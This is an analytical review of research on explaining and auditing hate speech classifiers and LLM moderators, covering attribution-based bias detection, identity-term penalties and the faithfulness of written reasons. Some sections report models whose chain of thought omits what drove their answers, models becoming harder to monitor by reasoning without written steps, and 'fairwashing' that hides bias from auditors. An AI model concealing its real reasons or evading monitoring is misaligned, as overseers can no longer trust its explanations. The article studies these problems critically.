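They scored each prediction for individual unfairness and for reliance on identity terms. They defined individual unfairness as the gap between the model's confidence in its verdict and its average confidence in that verdict when the identity term is swapped for each of the other groups. Reliance is the largest attribution, ignoring its sign, that any identity term in the post receives. Suppose a model gives "My Muslim neighbours are moving out" a 60% probability of being toxic, but gives the same sentence 30% with "Christian" and 40% with "Jewish". The average of the other two is 35%, so the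 unfairness is 25 points. If deleting "Muslim" lowers the probability to 32%, the reliance measured by occlusion is 28 points.

A method can detect unfairness if reliance is high where unfairness is high. The table gives the correlation between reliance and unfairness for race on Civil Comments. It also gives each method's comprehensiveness, which is the standard deletion test of faithfulness.

| Attribution method | BERT: correlation with unfairness | BERT: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: correlation with unfairness | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness |
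|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, size only | 0.66 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 22.5 |
| Occlusion, with sign | 0.62 | 13.2 | 0.27 | 20.1 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.5 | 0.14 | 10.3 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 4.8 | 0.32 | 12.3 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 11.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 10.7 | 0.04 | 14.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 6.0 | 0.02 | 11.5 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.1 | – | – |

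Occlusion detected unfairness best for BERT, and gradients combined by the L2 norm did so for Qwen3-4B. Averaging the same gradients instead made them almost useless. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the mean depends on getting the direction of each word's effect right, while the L2 norm uses only the size of the gradients. The correlations for Qwen3-4B are modest. Even a correlation of 0.32 means that reliance accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness, compared with more than two-fifths for the best method on BERT.

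Occlusion's success is also less surprising because it is nearly the same test as the unfairness measure, except that it deletes the identity term instead of replacing it. Anyone who has a list of identity terms and can run the model could measure unfairness directly by swapping the terms, which for race takes one extra run per post. Attributions would be more useful for posts where a swap makes no sense, such as one about the Holocaust, but these correlations can't show how well attributions work there because they compare attributions with the results of swaps.

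Most of the unfairness in the study was also small. For ordinary BERT, it averaged 3.2 points for race and 0.7 for gender, so a typical swap would rarely have changed the classifier's decision.

### The most faithful method wasn't the best detector

DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the layers of the network, had the best comprehensiveness on BERT but only a middling correlation with unfairness. Occlusion with unsigned scores had the best correlation but almost the worst comprehensiveness. Wang and colleagues found no clear link between the two measures and advise against using faithfulness scores to choose a method for fairness work.

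That doesn't mean an unfaithful explanation can reveal bias, because the two tests use a method's word scores differently. Comprehensiveness depends on whether the method ranks the words within a post correctly, so that deleting the top ones lowers the classifier's score. Detecting bias depends on comparing the score of one word, such as "Black", across many posts. A method could rank the words in every post correctly and still give "Black" scores that aren't comparable between posts. Ignoring whether word scores were positive or negative sharply lowered occlusion's comprehensiveness on BERT, perhaps because the top words then included some that had reduced the classifier's score. On Qwen3-4B, however, it slightly raised comprehensiveness.

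In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) used texts labelled for gender or nationality to compare classifiers' fairness with their plausibility, meaning how well their highlights match human reasons. They called the two "orthogonal", so a classifier with more plausible highlights may be no fairer.

### Could people see the bias?

Spotting bias in an explanation is harder for a person than for a program that already has the list of suspect words. In a small study, Wang and colleagues showed annotators 48 posts about race with the model's explanations and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The researchers also asked how easy each explanation was to interpret.

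| Explanation | Correlation between ratings and measured unfairness | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, size only | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion, with sign | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Input-times-gradient, L2 norm | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Input-times-gradient, mean | −0.08 | 2.4 |

The explanation that people found easiest to interpret hardly helped them find bias. Four of the six annotators said explanations without signs helped them more because they contained less noise.

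With 48 posts, the true correlation behind the 0.43 could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.6, so the order of the top three means little. The study also had no group that saw only the post and the verdict. Some annotators may have guessed from the text alone which posts a biased model would misjudge, in which case the explanations helped less than the results suggest.

### Asking a language model instead

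A platform might prefer to ask a language model whether a decision was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this on 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B had made about posts mentioning race. They asked both Qwen3-4B and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B whether stereotypes or biases had influenced each prediction. In another version, the models picked the five words that had mattered most, and the researchers counted the prediction as biased if an identity term was among them. For comparison, the researchers also labeled half of the predictions as biased, choosing those with the highest gradient scores for identity terms.

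| Judge | Predictions called biased | Their average unfairness | Average unfairness of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient (L2 norm), top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B's direct answers were misleading, since the predictions it called biased were much fairer than the others. GPT-OSS-120B did better but flagged too few predictions. The 399 it flagged contained about 17% of all the unfairness measured, whereas the 2,000 selected by gradient contained about 98%. A more even comparison would have used only the top 399 by gradient. Both language models are also well behind today's best, which may be better at identifying biased predictions.

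The 0.09 is suspiciously low. When a model is almost certain of a prediction, changing any word barely moves its score, so the gradient and the effect of swapping a word are both tiny. The gradient may therefore have mainly separated uncertain decisions from certain ones, and only partly separated decisions that depended on race from those that didn't. Wang and colleagues also found that raw attributions detected bias better than normalised ones, which would be expected if much of the information was in their overall size. Ranking the same predictions by the model's own uncertainty would show how much the attributions add.

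### Choosing the fairer classifier

Before deployment, a platform has to choose between models, and attributions were a poor guide for that choice. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each encoder and four of each language model. They had tried to make most of these versions fairer, for example by balancing the training data or adding an instruction not to use stereotypes. They ranked the versions by average reliance, measured on a few hundred validation posts, then checked the ranking against individual unfairness on the test posts.

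No attribution method consistently matched measuring unfairness directly on the validation posts. That direct measurement ranked the versions of the language models perfectly, and it usually needs less computation. Attributions probably fail at this because efforts to remove bias also change the attributions, so a reliance of 0.2 in one model doesn't mean the same as 0.2 in another.

Neither approach could predict which version would have the smallest gap between groups in false positives, missed hate or accuracy, which may be because the samples were small. With 150 harmless posts per group and a false positive rate of 10%, the measured gap has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, larger than many of the differences between versions. An audit for over-flagging needs many more harmless posts than a test of swapped names does.

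### Penalising the group's name

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) used attributions to correct a classifier. They trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab and tested it on 12,500 texts from the New York Times that contained one of 25 group names. They assumed the newspaper texts were harmless, apart from quotations. BERT flagged 22% of them, including a sentence about Africans' fear of "black against black" ethnic hatred.

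Deleting the group names from every post, in training and in use, cut the false flags by more than half. But it also hides whom a post attacks, and the classifier then missed more hate. Kennedy and colleagues left the names in and penalised their attributions:

total loss = classification loss + α Σ φ(*w*)²,

where φ(*w*) is the attribution for group name *w*, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They calculated φ by deleting the name and measuring how far the score fell, while a language model kept rewriting the words around it, and then averaging the results. The penalty therefore falls on what "Muslims" contributes in any surroundings. The classifier can still learn that "Muslims" and "vermin" together are hateful.

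| Training | News texts flagged | Hateful Gab posts found | Gab flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 22.2% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Group names deleted | 10.2% | 60.1% | 67.6% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 16.8% | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 9.9% | 69.4% | 64.3% |

The strong penalty did best on the news texts, but it made the classifier less precise on Gab. It wrongly flagged about 143 of the 1,214 harmless Gab posts in the test, compared with 107 for ordinary BERT, by a rough calculation from these averages. The mild penalty avoided that increase but removed less than half as many false flags on news. A developer who tested only on news texts would have chosen the strong penalty and missed the extra false flags on Gab.

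The penalty also changed which words had the most influence. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking, while "poisoned" and "infection" rose into the top 20. Kennedy and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the classifier had learned to recognise dehumanising language. But "stayed" (up 5,606 places) and "ought" (up 229) also reached the top 20, so some of the influence taken from group names probably went to new shortcuts.

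### What if the list is incomplete?

The penalty protects only the groups on the list. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) tested this by removing "woman" and "women" from Kennedy's list before training a classifier to detect misogyny. They used BPSN AUC, which is low when a classifier over-flags, to score it on artificial sentences about women.

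| Training | BPSN AUC | F1 score for hate on real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 66.6 | 70.2 |
| Kennedy's penalty, full list | 76.6 | 60.5 |
| Kennedy's penalty, two words missing | 67.4 | 43.7 |
| Attanasio's method, no list | 75.2 | 70.8 |

With the two words missing, nearly all the improvement disappeared and the classifier became much worse at its main task.

Attanasio's own method rewards BERT for spreading its attention. It starts from the observation that BERT builds its representation of a word it has overlearned, such as "girl", mostly from the word itself and ignores the context. The method measures the spread of attention by its entropy:

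*H*ᵢ = −Σ *a*ᵢⱼ log *a*ᵢⱼ,

where *a*ᵢⱼ is the share of attention that word *i* gives to word *j*, after averaging and rescaling. In a post of four words, a word that attends only to itself has an entropy of 1.27, and one that attends equally to all four has 1.39. Training minimises the classification loss minus α times the average entropy, summed over BERT's layers. Since the reward applies to every word, nobody has to decide in advance which groups need protection.

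The method corrected some errors that any list of group names would miss, such as a flag on a #MeToo post by a survivor of rape and abuse. The results were weaker in Italian, where BPSN AUC rose only from 47.5 to 48.7, still no better than chance. When Wang and colleagues retested the method on the encoders they studied, it lowered individual unfairness in half of the cases on Jigsaw but only a sixth on Civil Comments.

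Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about short lists. When they cut their gender list from 222 words for each gender to five pronouns, detection hardly suffered and the repair was only slightly worse. The two findings are compatible because pronouns are so common that a penalty on "she" probably affects how a model treats women in general. A list that leaves out "Muslim" is unlikely to contain another word that similarly affects how the model treats Muslims.

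### Which errors did the penalty correct?

Wang and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa with penalties based on several attribution methods, choosing α for the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Accuracy usually changed little. The gap between groups in false negatives shrank most consistently. For religion, the gaps in false positives and accuracy shrank too.

Over-flagging is a gap in false positives, and the evidence on that gap is less encouraging for race. With a penalty on identity terms' Integrated Gradients scores, BERT's gap in false negatives between posts about Black and white people fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, but its gap in false positives rose from 1.0 to 3.3. The table with these figures gives the same value, to two decimals, for the false positive gap and the accuracy gap, which may be a copying error. Even so, a platform shouldn't assume that penalising identity terms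 will stop over-flagging.

Combining a penalty with balanced training data reduced individual unfairness for race to 0.000, from about 1.5 with the penalty alone. The results for these combinations include neither accuracy nor error rates, so it is unclear whether the classifier still worked.

A classifier can ignore a group's name and still treat posts about the group unequally. Wang and colleagues added copies of the training posts with the groups swapped, then trained BERT on the larger set. Individual unfairness for race fell from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but the false positive gap rose from 0.5 to 5.9 and the false negative gap from 10.0 to 18.5. The classifier may have reacted to other words that are common in posts about one group, as Google's service may have done with posts about Muslims.

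Balkır and colleagues think such results reflect a conceptual mismatch between fairness measures, most of which compare outcomes, and explanations, which are supposed to show whether the process was fair. In practice, researchers usually check only whether a model uses words tied to a protected group. At best, that check leads to a "colourblind" model, and critics of algorithmic fairness have long argued that ignoring a characteristic doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A hate speech classifier also shouldn't ignore the group completely, because whether a post breaks the rule depends on whom it attacks.

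### Can a repaired classifier hide its bias?

Penalising attributions during training could make a classifier look fair while it remains biased. Balkır and colleagues call this "fairwashing" when it is deliberate, but a developer might also do it by accident.

Wang and colleagues checked for this by repeating their detection test on BERT models trained with penalties for relying on race. Occlusion and most L2-norm gradient methods still found the unfair predictions about as well as before. Attention became much worse at finding them, especially in models trained with a penalty on attention. Integrated Gradients also became somewhat less effective after training with gradient-based penalties. An auditor should therefore use a different explanation method from the one used in training, preferably one that changes the input and observes the output. This precaution covers accidental concealment,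 but Wang and colleagues didn't test a developer who was trying to defeat occlusion.

### Shortcuts nobody thought to look for

All these methods work best when someone already suspects a word. An unsuspected bias, such as the earlier classifier's reaction to a football club's name, is harder to find. An attribution explains one post, so developers can see the club's name highlighted only if they happen to open a post that mentions it. Balkır and colleagues point out that developers must therefore decide which biases to look for before they start. Even if an explanation reveals a bias, it doesn't show how many other posts that bias affects.

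Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this problem on images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted a shortcut in the training pictures, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of young children's hands, and confirmed that the trained model relied on it. When a test image contained the tag, attributions usually highlighted it. But they often gave a false alarm by highlighting the tag even for a model that ignored it. Attributions were also unreliable at showing that a model relied on a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

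They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for models that relied on a planted shortcut.

| What participants saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
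| Attributions (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people slightly more cautious, but no group rejected the faulty model without a warning. When warned, only the people who saw scores for named concepts rejected it. These scores measure how strongly the model depends on a feature the user has defined, such as "hospital tag", so the user must first name the feature they suspect.

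*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to compare explanations from models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some methods may be able to detect an unknown shortcut. Adebayo's own figures are compatible with this. On images without the tag, most attribution methods gave only weakly similar pictures for the faulty and the sound model, so the explanations did change. However, a developer rarely has a sound model to compare with, and a changed picture doesn't identify the cause.

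With text, unlike images, a developer can average a word's scores over thousands of posts. Attanasio and colleagues did this with attention entropy and listed the words with the lowest entropy, which are those BERT had learned in the narrowest context. Most were slurs and sexual insults, but the lists also included "girls", "trying" and "okay". A list of identity terms would have missed "trying". Low entropy is only a hint, so the developer would still need to add the word to harmless posts, or replace it in them, and see whether the verdict changes.

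### Why dialect remains out of reach

A list of identity terms does not help with unfair flagging of African American English (AAE). *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) measures dialect bias with the same kind of statistical model as the early studies. The model gives one number for the whole tweet, so developers have no single word whose attribution they could inspect or penalise.

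The ICLR study covers less of the problem than its title suggests. Wang and colleagues excluded posts with slurs, reasoning that a slur can reasonably count as evidence of toxicity. That makes sense for testing how models treat neutral names, but it removes the reclaimed slurs that classifiers often misjudge. The study also excluded models that reason before they answer.

Even a correct attribution may not help with reclaimed slurs. Balkır and colleagues describe a reader unfamiliar with reclaimed slurs, who will think the flag was justified if the explanation highlights the slur. The explanation is faithful and plausible, but the reader doesn't notice the classifier's error because they make the same one.

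Biased labels, which Sabadin and colleagues also see as part of the problem, create the same difficulty during training. A classifier trained on the original labels may rely on the same words that its annotators found offensive, so its attributions would agree with their judgement. The developer needs new labels from people who know the dialect before any explanation can count as evidence of an error.

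### Are explanations worse for some groups?

An explanation method could be less accurate for posts about one group. If it usually identified "gay" when that word caused a flag but missed "Muslim", an auditor would correct one bias and overlook the other. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) proposed a way to measure such differences in accuracy and found that Integrated Gradients and SHAP were more likely than other methods to have these differences.

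In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) compared the faithfulness, stability and simplicity of explanations for sentences about men and women, using six attribution methods and five language models. The difference was statistically significant in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of model, method, measure, dataset and training run, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In 54.8%, it was at least 0.2 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a small effect.

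The headline figure probably exaggerates the problem for hate speech. In two of the four datasets, the model predicted whether a sentence, or its subject, was male or female. Comparing explanations for men and women there also meant comparing explanations of two different answers, which could differ for reasons unrelated to fairness. A third dataset, of criminal records used to predict reoffending, is closer to moderation because the model doesn't predict gender. Differences in comprehensiveness and sufficiency were still significant in 63% of its runs. They didn't consistently favour men or women, and their direction depended more on the model than on the explanation method.

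None of this work measured explanations of hate speech classifiers. In the earlier test of necessity and sufficiency, though, LIME gave "Muslims" a score near zero, and an auditor who relied on that score would have cleared a classifier that flagged most harmless mentions of Muslims.

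## Can the written reasons of a language model be believed?

An attribution can score how much a slur contributed to a classifier's verdict, but it can't show that the author is using the slur affectionately with a friend. An LLM moderator can explain that in writing, and it can also name the rule that applies and the group that the post attacks. However, it can write an equally fluent reason when something other than that reason caused its verdict.

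### Reasons before the verdict and after it

An LLM moderator writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the policy and post in the prompt and on what the model has already written, so the order of the answer matters.

Suppose the policy bans attacks on nationalities and the post is "Venezuelans are useless". If the model answers "Hateful, because the post calls a nationality useless", it produced the verdict before the reason, so the written reason can't have caused the verdict. The reason could still be accurate if the insult to a nationality is what led the model to that verdict, but the answer alone can't establish that.

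The model could instead write that the policy covers nationalities, that Venezuelans are a nationality and that "useless" is an attack, and only then write "hateful". Researchers call such reasoning a chain of thought. It is part of the model's input when the model produces the verdict, so it can affect the outcome. But the word "Venezuelans" alone might have led to the same verdict, whatever the model wrote in between.

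### A moderation model that reads the policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download and run. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer gives the model a policy and a text, and the model writes a chain of thought and then a conclusion. A gaming forum, for example, could supply its own rule about cheating.

OpenAI had developed the approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched correct judgements by human experts. OpenAI describes the reward as depending on the verdict, so a chain of thought that reached the right verdict for a bad reason could be rewarded as much as a sound one.

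In the announcement, OpenAI invites developers to read the chain of thought to understand how the model reaches its decisions. But in a technical report published the same day, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), it warns that the reasoning can contain "hallucinated content", including language that doesn't reflect the developer's policy. A moderator who reads that a post breaks the rule on dehumanisation should therefore check that the policy has such a rule.

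OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the chain of thought, which is one reason it can contain errors. That was probably sensible, because rewarding a model for good-looking reasons could make them more plausible without making them more faithful. Similarly, training a classifier's attention on human rationales can change its highlights while its decisions stay nearly the same.

The verdicts were also far from perfect. In one internal test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of the texts right, and the bigger GPT-5 with reasoning got 43.2%. Each model therefore gave more than half of the texts at least one wrong label, although most individual labels may have been right. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, so a platform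 may have to choose between more accurate verdicts and written reasons.

### Does the reasoning cause the answer?

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, that a model's written reasons can omit what influenced its answer. In one test, they biased the prompt by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and justify it with reasoning that rarely mentioned the pattern. On questions involving social stereotypes, the models justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

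Those models lacked the training in step-by-step reasoning that newer models receive. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models with that training by adding a hint about the answer to the question. When the models used the hint, their chain of thought mentioned it less than 20% of the time in many of the settings tested. A group's name in a post could similarly make a moderation model more likely to answer "hateful" without appearing in the model's stated reasons.

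Newer models also depend less on written steps. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out its working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models which predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing down their steps.

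BERT can judge a ten-word post without writing any reasoning, so a current model hardly needs a chain of thought to decide that "Venezuelans are vermin" is hateful. The written steps may matter more when a policy is long and has exceptions, such as one for people who quote an insult to condemn it.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) makes a formal version of this argument about guard models, which screen chatbot requests. Let ŷ₀ be the verdict that the model would give from the text alone, and ŷ its verdict after reasoning. Developers train such models on reasoning that supports the correct label, then favour reasoning whose verdict matches that label. According to the paper, both steps teach the model to stay with its initial verdict:

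P(ŷ = ŷ₀) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is small. The model also produces its reasoning from the text alone, so the reasoning adds no new information about the right label. It could still help in the way that written working helps with long division, but not if the verdict almost never changes.

The claim about training is doubtful, because rewarding correct verdicts could also teach a model to abandon a wrong first impression. The paper has some experimental support, since an encoder trained with standard techniques and using no reasoning did at least as well as the guard model that reasoned. A platform can also estimate ε for its own moderator by getting each verdict with and without reasoning. If the two verdicts differ on only 1% of posts, the written reasoning did not change the outcome for the other 99%.

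A moderator's reasoning must also apply the platform's own rules. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that the rationale should be grounded in the policy and that the verdict should follow from the rationale. A model could fail the first requirement by flagging a post under a rule that doesn't exist, even if the verdict follows from its rationale. It could fail the second by writing that a user is only quoting an insult and then flagging the post anyway.

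### How HateXScore grades an explanation

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, tried to turn such requirements into an automatic score for written explanations. The score is the average of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- **Hate-type check:** 1 if the explanation states a conclusion, such as "text is hateful", and 0 otherwise.
- **Quotation faithfulness:** how far the model's probability of "hateful" moves when the software masks the words that the explanation quotes. For a "non-hateful" verdict, it is 1 minus that change. An explanation that quotes nothing, or the whole post, gets 0.
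- **Target-group identification:** 1 if the explanation names a group on a list of protected groups, and 0 otherwise. For hateful posts, the explanation must also connect the group to the hate.
- **Consistency check:** 1 if a "hateful" verdict comes with quotation faithfulness of at least 0.3 and a named group, or if a "non-hateful" verdict comes with quotation faithfulness below 0.3 and no named group. Otherwise it is 0.

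For a hateful verdict, quotation faithfulness is essentially the comprehensiveness test, with the quoted words as the rationale. Suppose a model flags "Venezuelans are vermin" as an attack on Venezuelans and quotes "vermin". If masking that word lowers the probability of a hateful verdict from 0.90 to 0.20, quotation faithfulness is 0.70. If the other three components each score 1, the HateXScore is (1 + 0.70 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.925.

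Unlike an ordinary deletion test, HateXScore also checks part of the basis for the decision, using a list of protected groups. The default list comes from the United Nations, but a platform can substitute its own or use the built-in lists for Meta, YouTube and Twitter. The score also falls when an explanation is obviously defective. In one example, replacing the quoted slur in an explanation with an invented phrase cut the score from 1 to 0.5, and omitting the name of the targeted group had the same effect.

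Hu and Lee asked seven models for verdicts and explanations on six datasets in English, Chinese and Korean. The table gives accuracy and quotation faithfulness (QF) for two of the English datasets.

| Model | HateCheck: accuracy | HateCheck: QF | HateXplain: accuracy | HateXplain: QF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.922 | 0.813 | 0.766 | 0.677 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.927 | 0.751 | 0.635 | 0.640 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.832 | 0.632 | 0.702 | 0.607 |
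| Mistral-7B | 0.853 | 0.156 | 0.670 | 0.195 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.704 | 0.096 | 0.310 | 0.294 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.838 | 0.554 | 0.555 | 0.447 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.851 | 0.334 | 0.571 | 0.365 |

Mistral-7B classified about 85% of the HateCheck posts correctly, yet its quotation faithfulness was less than a fifth of GPT-4o's. Part of this gap may come from its writing style. The prompt required an explanation but not quotations, and the software searches for words that the explanation shares with the post, so a model that paraphrases can score 0. When Hu and Lee added two worked examples to the prompt, Mistral's quotation faithfulness on HateCheck rose from 0.156 to 0.464, while its accuracy rose only from 0.853 to 0.879.

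Hu and Lee also argue that larger models give better verdicts without giving much better explanations. From Gemma-2B to Gemma-27B, accuracy on HateXplain rose from 0.310 to 0.571, while quotation faithfulness rose only from 0.294 to 0.365. But 0.310 is worse than guessing, and it is inconsistent with the F1 score of 0.556 in the same row, because the highest F1 possible at that accuracy is about 0.47. Perhaps unreadable answers counted as errors in one figure but not the other. The HateCheck results are better evidence, since Gemma-27B was slightly more accurate than Gemma-9B but had much lower quotation faithfulness.

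All seven models are old, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current LLM moderator would achieve. The scores do show that a platform can't infer the quality of a model's reasons from its accuracy.

### A bad flag can outscore a correct clearance

HateXScore can give a high score to the explanation for a wrongly flagged post. Suppose a model flags "I am a gay man and proud" as hate speech, and its explanation quotes "gay" as a word that demeans gay men. If masking "gay" lowers the predicted probability of hate speech from 0.80 to 0.25, quotation faithfulness is 0.55. The explanation passes the other three checks, so its HateXScore is 0.89.

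Suppose a better model clears the post, quotes "gay" and explains that the author mentions gay men without attacking them. Masking the word changes the probability by only 0.02, so quotation faithfulness is 0.98. But the explanation fails the consistency check because it names a group while the verdict is "non-hateful". Its score is (1 + 0.98 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.745, which is lower than the wrong flag's score. Yet the ideal explanation for clearing a harmless identity term has to name the group in order to explain why the mention is harmless.

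Leaving the group out doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation then scores 0 for target-group identification. It also still fails the consistency check, which requires quotation faithfulness below 0.3 for cleared posts, even though the formula for those posts gives high values when masking makes little difference. This is probably a mistake, but even if Hu and Lee corrected it, an explanation for a cleared post could score at most 0.75, while an explanation for a flag can score 1. Choosing between models by their average HateXScore would therefore favor those that flag more.

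Two of Hu and Lee's examples show the same tendency. One post uses a form of the N-word common in African American English (AAE) to complain that people are lying before noon. The dataset labels the post "non-hateful", but the model flagged it, with the explanation that the slur presents Black people as dishonest. The explanation has a perfect score in their table, and Hu and Lee suggest that it may be more reliable than the label. The flag looks more like a familiar kind of false positive, since the model turned an everyday complaint into a claim about a race.

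The other post demands that the government cut immigration by at least 75%. The dataset labels it "hateful", but the model cleared it as a political opinion, which is defensible under a policy that allows criticism of immigration. The model's explanation scored 0.5.

But the published results may not follow the printed formula. For GPT-4o on the Korean dataset, 99.7% of explanations named a group and 98.0% passed the consistency check. Under the formula, an explanation that names a group can pass only if the verdict is "hateful", so GPT-4o must have called at least 97.7% of the posts hateful. Half of the posts were harmless, so its accuracy could be at most about 52%, but the table lists 74%. Either the table contains an error, or Hu and Lee used a different formula or averaged over only some of the posts.

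The researchers also compared the score with human judgement. Three annotators with moderation experience assessed 600 of GPT-4o's explanations, judging among other things whether the quoted words had influenced the verdict. For quotations, the annotators' agreement on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.758, and it rose to 0.783 when the researchers added the automatic score as a fourth rater. But the annotators couldn't observe what had influenced GPT-4o, so their agreement is evidence only that the score tracks plausibility.

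When a model's verdict contradicted the dataset label, the annotators preferred the verdict 74.8% of the time if its HateXScore was above 0.5, and 22.7% of the time otherwise. A high score may therefore help to find wrong labels. But the better explanations may simply have persuaded the annotators, whether or not the verdicts were correct.

### Persuasive reasons for the wrong verdict

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of persuasion directly in an earlier study, *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. They took 100 tweets from HateXplain and told GPT-3 to explain why each was hateful, then why it was not, and the model wrote both explanations. One tweet suggested banning Nazis before worrying about its author's tweets. When told to explain why this tweet was hateful, GPT-3 wrote that it "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology".

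The researchers recruited 2,400 people to rate the tweets, shown with or without an explanation, from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). These are the average ratings for the short explanations.

| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled non-hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both, side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

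An explanation for the wrong verdict moved the average by about 0.4 to 0.5 points in either direction, while showing both explanations left it almost unchanged. When GPT-3 reasoned step by step for both sides, the text averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 readers never scrolled to the end.

The study's best-known result is that GPT-3's explanations led people to misjudge about 20% of the tweets. That figure probably exaggerates the effect, because it compares the majority view of three people who saw an explanation with that of three different people who didn't. Two such groups would disagree about some borderline tweets anyway, and HateXplain's annotators had been split over half of the 100 tweets. GPT-3 was also instructed to defend a given verdict, so the experiment measures how persuasive its arguments were, not how often it would mislead a moderator without that instruction.

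*Explain the Flag* (2026) is closer to real use because its models explained their own verdicts on English, French and Greek texts. When a verdict was wrong, the explanation tended to add details that justified it, and some explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. The writing usually remained fluent, but evaluators gave the content lower marks, so they noticed at least some of the problems.

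In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in an imitation social media feed and choose the law that each post broke. An AI recommended a single law to one group, with a short rationale, and gave another group arguments for and against several laws, with no recommendation. A third group had no help. Each participant in the two AI-assisted groups received correct advice about one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice about another.

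| People who chose the right law | One recommendation with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong advice | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The small difference when the advice was correct could easily be due to chance, but the large difference when it was wrong is strong evidence against showing only the case for one answer. The most damaging mistakes were close to the right answer, such as recommending the law on incitement when the post broke the law on hate speech. Recommending an irrelevant law misled fewer people.

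The experiment can't separate the effect of the written rationale from that of the recommendation, because nobody saw a recommendation without a rationale. Some posts also concerned drug sales or banned symbols rather than hate speech. People took longer when they saw both sides, with a median of 236 seconds against 204 when the advice was correct, and the reasons they wrote in their own reports didn't reliably improve.

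### Asking the model again

One way to test a language model's written reasons is to ask the model whether they are enough to justify its decision. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to three Llama models and one Ministral model on five datasets, after each model had decided whether a text was toxic and listed its reasons.

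Replies from the largest model, Llama-70B, affirmed its reasons for more than 90% of the texts. Llama-8B's replies rated its reasons sufficient for about 40% to 60% of the texts, but still included extra reasons at least 80% of the time. When Ministral-8B was asked whether it had left out anything in the text, its replies rated the original reasons sufficient only three times across all five datasets. Many of its other replies did not address the question.

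Mothilal and colleagues also expected each reason for calling a text toxic to be sufficient by itself, and all four models did poorly by that standard. The standard fits toxicity better than hate speech, because a hate speech verdict may need two reasons together, such as "the post names a nationality" and "the post calls people vermin." A model that rates the first of these as insufficient by itself is right.

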